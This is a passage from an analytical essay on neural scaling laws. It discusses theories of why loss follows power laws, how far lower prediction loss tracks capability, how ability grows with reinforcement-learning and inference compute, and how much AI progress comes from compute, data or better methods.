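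The argument then turns on noise. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of a size proportional to D^(−1/2). A learner can detect a real link only if it is stronger than that, so it can make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). More data lets it look further back. If it quickly learns to use whatever is in range, the loss depends only on how much uncertainty remains at that distance:

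reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Ten times the data should therefore remove 35% of the reducible loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. When they trained GPT-2-style models on different amounts of each text, the loss fell at close to the predicted rates.

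This is the strongest evidence that data can set the slope, because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the learning curves. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained models, because there are far too many possible contexts to measure it directly. Several model designs, including some that aren't Transformers, gave matching values. The evidence is also limited to contexts of a few tens of tokens, while the largest current models can take in over 100,000.

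Even so, the formula holds only for learners that quickly master what is in range, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have much worse slopes. They also allow for better learners. In some artificial languages, convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, learn from less data than Transformers do. It is an open question whether a brain belongs with the Transformers or with some better class of learner.

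### Power laws from data that contain none

All the explanations so far attribute the power laws to the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tested whether the data need any special structure. It replaced text with random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. At each step the walker picks a link from its current point, each with equal chance, and a two-layer Transformer has to predict the next point. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, and the points don't form a smooth surface.

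The loss followed power laws anyway, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted clearly worse in both cases.

Even simple counting would produce a power law for data. If someone predicted each step from counts of how often each point followed each other point, the excess loss would fall in proportion to 1/D, because random errors in the counts average out at that rate. A power law by itself is therefore weak evidence for any theory, and a theory needs to explain the exponent. The experiment shows that data without power laws can produce a power law in the loss, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the frequencies in real text.

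A second set of experiments suggests that they do, or at least that something about the text does. The same kind of network learned text in which each token depends only on the one before, then text generated by a one-layer and a two-layer Transformer, then real text. The exponent for model size went from 0.98 to 0.55 and then to about 0.50 for the last two, while the exponent for data stayed between about 0.4 and 0.55. Yet a two-layer network with a more conventional scheme for setting its initial weights and learning rates had a model-size exponent of only 0.35 on the same real text. (The batch size and length of context also differed, so the comparison isn't clean.)

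### Slopes set by the learner

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents of present-day language models come from the models themselves. The last step of a language model, softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident, the corrections it receives in training weaken, and the part of the loss this affects falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. When every step uses new text, data grows in proportion to training time, so the exponent for data is also one third.

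The proposed explanation for how loss falls with model size has two parts. A network represents more concepts than its width can keep separate, so they interfere with one another, and the loss from this interference is inversely proportional to width. The network's layers also do similar work and average out one another's errors, which makes another part of the loss inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so doubling both width and depth takes eight times the parameters. Because this halves both parts of the loss, the exponent is again one third.

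With the best split of compute between model size and data, the predicted exponent for compute is one sixth, or about 0.167. The two Chinchilla fits gave 0.154 and 0.178. Their data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, also fall on either side of the predicted one third. The agreement is good, but the data estimates are far enough apart that many other values would also fall between them.

If Liu and Gore are right, changing the text changes the coefficients but not the exponents, and a brain would share the slope only if it had similar bottlenecks. They suggest that the theory based on text statistics may describe early training, when the slope depends on the data, and that their own may describe later training, when the slope is one third regardless of the data.

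Other experiments find that the learner affects the exponent. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists one by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on models that calculate the forces between atoms. In it, networks trained on the same data and task had different exponents depending on whether the symmetries of physics were built in. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) changed only the optimizer in a simplified model that theorists often use. The exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.31, so halving the loss takes about 9 times the parameters instead of about 320 times. It is unknown whether large language models would benefit in the same way, and the advantage may shrink as models grow.

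### Beating the power law by choosing data

A learner can also change the curve by choosing which examples to learn from. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, observed that under a power law, cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data, so most of the extra examples must be nearly redundant. Their method trains a network briefly, uses it to score how hard each example is, and then trains a new network on only the hardest ones.

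Always keeping the same fraction of examples doesn't help in the long run, because the error eventually returns to a power law with the old exponent. A lasting gain requires discarding a larger fraction as the pool grows. In the mathematical model, each example kept then adds a steady amount of information, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept. When the pool is small, it is best to keep the easy examples instead, because a network that hasn't learned the basics gets little from the exceptions.

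Image classifiers trained on three standard datasets did improve faster than a power law. But the advantage depends on scoring the examples well. In the mathematical model, even a modest error in the scores made it useless to discard more than about three quarters of the pool, and the power law returned. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Sorscher and colleagues could drop only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based methods generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the largest gains should be.

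The exponential curve is well established in theory, but in practice it has appeared only over a limited range. Even so, it shows that the power law for data describes learners that take examples as they come, and isn't a fixed limit on learning. Selecting examples reduces how many the learner has to study, but someone still has to collect the large pool and sort through it.

### What the theories leave undecided

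An experiment could distinguish between two of these theories. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula gives different slopes for simple stories and Wikipedia articles, while Liu and Gore expect a slope of one third for both once training is far enough along. Existing results don't do this, because the tests on stories and articles were small and the model families Liu and Gore fitted differ in many ways besides their training text.

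The measured exponents are also too uncertain to establish why the curves are power laws. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately, the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. A review of open problems, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), notes that exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, for reasons that theory only partly explains. No rigorous analysis yet covers the Transformer.

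I read this evidence as showing that the slope depends on both the data and the learner. A brain could therefore have exactly the same slope as a language model, but we have no particular reason to expect it. The theories are even less informative about the coefficients, which determine how much data a learner needs even when the slope is the same.

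## Whether lower prediction error means more capability

A scaling law forecasts how well a model will predict text, but people usually want to know whether the model can fix a program or prove a theorem. The argument from scale therefore depends on a second step, that lower prediction error brings more capability. The two are closely linked in models fresh from pretraining, but the link became much looser once developers began to put large amounts of compute into the stages after pretraining.

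### Why prediction takes knowledge and inference

*Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024) calls next-word prediction on a large body of text "massively multi-task learning". One of its examples is the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to". Grammar rules out "aardvark", but choosing between "drink" and "study" takes some knowledge of students. Other texts need other skills. To predict the total on an invoice for 12 chairs at £35 each, a model has to multiply. To predict a line of code that calls a function defined 200 lines earlier, it has to track which inputs the function takes and in what order.

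People often make the same argument in terms of compression. If a model gives a token probability *p*, a program can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into less space. The rule for addition takes up far less space than a table of a million sums, and it also gives the answers to sums that aren't in the table. A model that compresses new text well must therefore have found some of the rules behind it. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team thinks of pretraining this way and therefore trusts loss over benchmark scores.

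This shows that a perfect predictor would need many skills, but not how low a real model's loss must be before it has a particular skill. Loss is an average that weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, yet its average loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats. Slightly better predictions of where writers put commas could lower the loss by the same amount.

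A good predictor also has to predict people's mistakes. If a text looks like the work of a weak student, the most probable next line may be a wrong answer, even when the model could have produced the right one. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge.

The measured link between prediction error and capability is nevertheless strong. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about thirty public models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits to encode new text had higher average scores. The correlation was about −0.95, so differences in compression statistically accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in scores.

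These models had not gone through the training stages after pretraining, which now contribute so much to capability. The relation also can't stay linear over a wide enough range, because scores on a multiple-choice test start near the level of guessing and can't exceed 100%. It has to flatten at both ends, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch.

### Loss and ability in OpenAI's models

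Pachocki published OpenAI's own loss figures in November 2026, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. With natural logarithms, which Raschka uses to explain the chart, e^(−loss) gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the token that actually came next:

| | Loss | Typical probability of the true next token |
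|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI took the test text from its own code, so these losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 on other text.

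An improvement from 37% to 47% applies to every token, so its effect compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a loss lower by 0.23 makes the true text e²³, or about ten billion, times more probable. This is one reason to think that a small difference in loss could accompany a difference in ability as large as that between GPT-3.5 and a model that does original mathematics.

The models rank in the order the premise predicts. But the later models also had more reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the figures how much of their mathematical ability came from lower loss. Pachocki's expectation for the range around 0.69 is a real forecast, but a loose one because it doesn't specify the abilities.

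The timing is harder to reconcile with a tight link between loss and capability. Cotra and Denain fitted a line to the losses of OpenAI's models by date and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Progress on tasks sped up in the middle of the first period, though it should have been slow until 2026 if lower loss were the main source of capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates this speedup to April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast as before, and notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

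OpenAI's models show the same thing. On Epoch's scale, GPT-3.5 scored 119 and GPT-4 scored 126, a gain of 7 points for a drop in loss of 0.08. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 152, a further gain of 26 points, though at the average rate OpenAI's loss would have fallen by only about 0.06. Epoch's margins of error are wide for the older models (115 to 133 for GPT-4), but not wide enough to explain a difference that large.

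Some of the slowness may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which began with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and loss per token understates the improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to test on.

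### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan objected that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his main comparison, which uses OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's public scores, in the last column, are close to it:

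| Model | Loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet their scores differ by up to 22 points on Anthropic's scale. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below both o1 and o3. That ordering is unlikely to be noise, since the upper end of Epoch's margin of error for GPT-4.5 (139.3) is below the lower ends for o1 (139.9) and o3 (143.9). Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

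Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually sets a lower bound on what it can do, but no upper bound. From the loss, we can estimate roughly the least a model will be able to do after some ordinary training to follow instructions, but not how much more it could do after extensive reinforcement learning or with time to reason. The loss on a token measures how well the model predicts it immediately, not whether the model could find the answer after a page of working. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki accepts this too, noting that reasoning step by step doesn't reduce perplexity.

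GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 illustrate the lower bound. Neither is a reasoning model, so comparing them is fairer than comparing GPT-4.5 with o3, although their later training surely differed in other ways. The model with the lower loss, by about 0.03, scored 10 points higher. So the figures that count against loss as a full measure of ability also provide some evidence that lower loss helps. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

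Even the lower bound is only a tendency. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to text that contains one, but could still be arbitrarily capable. No developer would build such a model by accident, but the example shows that loss is a measure of what a model has learned, and that someone could change the loss without changing the model's useful abilities much.

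Ivanov also tried to divide progress between the two sources. He fitted a formula to 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The formula predicts a model's Epoch score from its release date and its loss before later training, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. The remaining 6.4 points a year came with lower loss.

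By this estimate, each source contributed about half. The date stands in for everything that changed over the period, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the formula can't separate their effects. The formula describes a group of models whose losses varied a lot, and Ivanov isn't sure it applies to closed models. At OpenAI, where loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the share from other sources must have been much larger.

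Ivanov's data do resolve one objection to OpenAI's chart, which is that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code might exaggerate their general improvement. He measured loss separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all newer than the models' training data, and the type of text made little difference to the result.

### Why single abilities are hard to predict from loss

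The scores above combine many benchmarks, which averages out much of the irregularity in individual results. Predicting a single ability is harder, partly because of how tests convert a model's probabilities into scores.

A larger model can have a lower loss than a small one on the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still get the question wrong when the small one gets it right. For example, on a question with four options, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 20% and the wrong ones 10%, 5% and 5%, with the remaining 60% going to other continuations of the text. The model is marked correct because the right answer is the most probable of the four. A larger model might give the right answer 30% but a tempting wrong answer 35%. Its loss on the right answer is 1.20 nats, down from the small model's 1.61, but it is marked wrong.

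Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right answer, but its score on a four-option multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the three wrong ones. To predict the score, a forecaster must also know how those three probabilities change with scale, and they may rise or fall. Scoring then discards more information by reducing each answer to right or wrong. Researchers who tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks found that each step from raw probabilities to final score weakened the statistical relation with scale.

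Forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore less reliable than forecasts of loss, but some are accurate. One attempt used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight tasks. The forecasts came within 2 percentage points on four tasks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. On those last four, a model's score also fluctuated between neighbouring points in the same training run, so no forecast could have been very accurate.

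In tests with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitting a curve directly from training compute to benchmark accuracy gave better forecasts than the more obvious procedure of predicting loss from compute and then converting loss into a score. In the two-stage procedure, errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Predicting loss is thus not always a useful step in forecasting capability from compute, even for models that have had only pretraining.

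### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

As language models grew, some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Models up to a certain size failed a task almost completely, and then a larger one succeeded much of the time. Researchers called such abilities emergent, and the usual definition adds that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If that were true of the abilities we care about most, smooth scaling laws would not help us much in predicting them.

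Critics replied that the method of scoring produces much of the suddenness. Imagine a calculation with ten steps, each of which the model must get right, and suppose that errors on different steps are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. Treating each step as a single token, its loss on a step is −ln *p*:

| Loss on each step (nats) | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
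|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 such problems, a model with 50% accuracy per step would probably solve none, and one with 70% would solve about three. Both would look incapable, though the second had learned a good deal. Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% is a smaller gain than raising it from 50% to 80%, but it takes the model from failing nearly all the problems to solving most of them.

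Someone who measured accuracy on single steps would have seen steady improvement throughout and could have forecast the jump, but the forecast would still be sensitive to small errors. When accuracy per step is around 95%, an error of one percentage point in predicting it changes the predicted success rate on the task by about six points. On a task of a hundred steps, a rise from 95% to 96% per step would nearly triple the success rate, from 0.6% to 1.7%.

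The critics' account explains why the score rises suddenly, but for a person who needs all ten steps to be correct, the ability really does appear suddenly. The table also leaves out self-correction. A model that can find and fix its own mistakes may do far better on long tasks than *p*¹⁰ implies, and this is one way that training after pretraining could raise success without much change in loss.

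Scoring doesn't explain every jump, either. Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on artificial subtasks, and it learned each one abruptly, so those jumps came from the learning itself. Researchers can't tell from a total score whether a given ability jumps for that reason or because of the scoring. They need to measure how performance on the ability's smallest parts changes with scale.

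### How capability grows with reinforcement learning

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is evidence against loss as a measure of ability. It is much weaker evidence against compute as a cause, because reinforcement learning and the long reasoning it teaches also use compute. The pretraining formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, omits both. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3, which would correspond to a gain of 6.5 points on Anthropic's scale if nothing else had changed.

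Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling over 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip) to find out how ability depends on this kind of compute. In most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters practised mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They set aside 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured the model's pass rate on them, averaged over 16 attempts at each. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

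pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, a model achieves 80% of the possible gain at four times C_mid and 94% at sixteen times C_mid.

This has a lot in common with the power laws for loss, though it looks quite different. When C is large, the distance left to the ceiling is nearly proportional to C^(−B), just as the reducible loss shrinks as a power of compute. The important difference is that the floor on loss comes mostly from the unpredictability of the text, while the ceiling A in these experiments depended on the training method. The best method had a ceiling of 0.61.

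Because of rounding, the programs that generate answers and the programs that train the model calculate slightly different probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using more precise numbers in the last layer of the network, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra compute would have brought the less precise version to 0.61. Other changes, such as averaging errors differently over a batch of answers, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that were ahead at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones.

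Khatri and colleagues also used the curve and the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run to predict the next 50,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, far less than the Delphi project's forecasts of loss, so it was a much easier test.

The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model trained repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 problems, and shouldn't be taken as a limit on reinforcement learning in general. The results also depend on the pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments, notes that a larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That fits Pachocki's view that later training makes use of what the model learned in pretraining. It is therefore difficult to separate how much each stage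 contributes to a reasoning model's ability, since each makes the other more effective.

These experiments support the claim that more compute of this kind causes more capability, because the method and model stayed the same while the compute grew. They don't support using total training compute as a guide to ability. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from China, took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Adding that compute to the total would barely move the model along a scaling-law graph, even though the reinforcement learning taught it to reason.

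### How capability grows with inference compute

A model can also perform better by using more compute after training. *o1 a technical primer* describes training compute as improving a model's predictions and inference compute as improving its decisions. It also notes that Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* was about search as well as learning, so the original argument already covered this use of compute.

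The first detailed public figures came with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) contains two graphs in which o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, rises smoothly as compute increases on a logarithmic scale. In one graph the extra compute goes into reinforcement learning and in the other into thinking time. OpenAI also tested what happens when a model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts:

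| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% |
| o1-preview | 45% | 57% |
| o1 | 74% | 83% |

Answering each question 64 times takes about 64 times the compute. It removed less than 5% of GPT-4o's errors and about a third of o1's. Even with 64 attempts, GPT-4o scored far below o1 with one, so the training that taught o1 to reason improved its score in a way that repetition could not. With 1,000 answers per question and a trained scoring program to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

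As a model votes over more answers to each question, its score approaches a limit, which is the share of questions on which its most common answer is correct. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 65 independent answers will be right about 95% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 95% of the time.

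On some tests, taking a vote among many answers barely improves a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77.3% with one answer and 78.0% with a vote among 64, and the vote slightly lowered its score on the biology questions. Evidently, o1 made its remaining mistakes consistently.

The limit is much higher if something can recognize a correct answer. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to in 1,000. OpenAI tried this on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, using a version of o1 with extra training in programming. With 50 submissions per problem, the number allowed for human contestants, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model, with the same loss, scored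 362, above the gold medal threshold.

The result with 50 submissions also depended on choosing well among the many more programs the model had written. OpenAI's selection method ran the programs on test cases and scored them. Random choices would have earned 156 points. More inference compute can make a rare success dependable when a computer can check the work, as in programming and formal proof, but without such a check, additional attempts mostly repeat answers the model was already likely to give.

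## How much progress comes from compute, from data and from better methods

The third premise of the argument from scale is that most progress in AI comes from compute and data rather than better methods. Testing it requires a common unit for improvements as different as a bigger computer and a better optimizer. Researchers use effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods and data since a reference date.

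Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times as much compute as last year's, using new methods that need a third as much compute as the old ones to reach any given loss. Last year's methods would have needed twelve times last year's compute to reach the same loss, so effective compute has risen twelvefold (4 × 3). With the original Chinchilla constants, that lowers the reducible loss by 32%. The extra compute alone would have lowered it by 19%, and the better methods alone by 16%.

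Because the two factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings. The fourfold increase from compute is two doublings and the threefold increase from better methods is about 1.6, so compute accounted for 56% of the growth and methods for 44%. This division assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which there is now good reason to doubt.

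### Estimates of the efficiency gain

Researchers can't measure efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. In AI, the estimate is the rise in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. It includes the effects of everything nobody measured, so gains from cleaner text are counted as better methods, and so are any errors in the compute figures.

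*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied this approach to hundreds of models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Between 2012 and 2023, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so by this estimate it accounted for just over 60% of the growth in effective compute.

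Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale, so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Part of the difference from the earlier figure may come from measuring benchmark scores instead of loss, since only the scores reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

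How much of the progress these rates explain depends on how fast compute was growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. The table gives the share of growth in effective compute that would come from efficiency at that rate, and at a slower one:

| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share from efficiency if compute grows 4.1-fold | Share if compute grows 2-fold |
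|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | 42% | 60% |
| Prices of open models | 3-fold | 44% | 61% |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 50% | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 56% | 72% |

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about eightfold a year to account for 60% of progress, and almost 300-fold to account for 80%. The guess is more plausible for a period when the compute used to train each model grew slowly.

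Newer models tend to be larger, so fitting a formula to historical data doesn't easily separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size. More data of the same kind can't fix this. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill, which found that correcting for this problem might reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the factor of 22,000. They took a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the Transformer itself, saved a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of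 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another.

Some improvements were too hard to test at that size, so Gundlach and colleagues took values from other studies. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, up to 3 for better text, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total came to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

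Their explanation is that the largest gains barely appear in small models. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and the Transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 nats. By extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and data as Chinchilla did, instead of following the 2020 advice, contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360.

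By this account, two changes supplied 88% of the gain (counted in doublings), and both are worth more in larger models. The Chinchilla correction changed the advice on how to split compute between model size and training data, not how any model learns. The old and new advice are nearly the same for models of the size the 2020 team trained, but the old advice becomes more wasteful as compute budgets grow.

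When a method's benefit grows with scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit for progress between the method and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who moves from an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOP to mixture of experts at 10²⁵ gains a factor of 400,000 in effective compute. The extra compute alone would have given a factor of 100,000 and the new method alone 1.1, which multiply to only 110,000. The remaining factor of 3.6 appears only when both change. It can be credited to either, so the method's contribution can be put at 4, which makes progress in methods look fast, or at 1.1, which makes the method look trivial.

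The measured speed of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without inventing anything. If these models are compared with an LSTM, their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. Some of the apparently steady progress in methods since 2017 may therefore come from a single invention, the Transformer, which became more valuable as compute grew.

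The exact figures are uncertain. Training a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000, and a small error in either slope changes the result a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. The historical data don't show the effect clearly either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tried formulas in which the scaling exponents improved over time, but the fitted improvements were negligible. That study credited the switch to Transformers with a factor of 60, close to the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2017 compute budgets, but the two studies disagree about whether the gain kept growing.

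Davidson thinks companies avoid most of the problem because they probably measure progress every few months, against their own recent methods. In another invented example, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and matches what the 2025 methods would have achieved with 10²⁶, a gain of about 3.3-fold. With only the 10²⁵ FLOP the company used in 2025, the new methods might match what the old ones would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. The bias remains, but it is much smaller than in a comparison that covers eleven years and a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

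The bias matters most for whether methods could drive progress if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to make use of them. In that case, even much better algorithms would soon stop helping. Gundlach and colleagues found a milder dependence on compute. Most of the changes they tested saved about the same fraction of compute at every size, although these were also the changes with small savings.

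### Better text and better models

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the effects of methods and data, which have always changed together in practice. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took an open recipe for building and training a language model, and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and include the network's design, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the starting values of the parameters. The collections run from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, which comes from much larger crawls of the web. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

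They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, because models that had learned from different kinds of text couldn't be compared by loss. Benchmark scores fluctuate more than loss does, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvement in text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of improvement in recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. A formula that adds an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so a newer recipe helped about as much with old text as with new.

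Together the two factors amount to a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than any estimate in the table above. The experiment covers only the pretraining of small models with public methods, so it could easily miss much of what the leading companies have gained.

The amount of data probably contributed little to the twelvefold gain, so the gain does little to support the premise that compute and the amount of data matter more than methods. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText already contained about 9 billion tokens. The newer collections helped mainly because they held better text. Their makers got better at extracting text from web pages and discarding the useless parts, and some trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Choosing text in this way is a method,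 even though it doesn't change the network itself.

Patel and Han argue that research on models still mattered, mainly because it made large runs possible. As networks and computing clusters grow, the corrections to the parameters can explode or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Many well-known innovations deal with these problems. FlashAttention, for example, makes part of a Transformer run faster without changing the number of FLOP, so its benefit doesn't show up in a measure of compute efficiency. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP also can't show the value of a method that keeps a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing.

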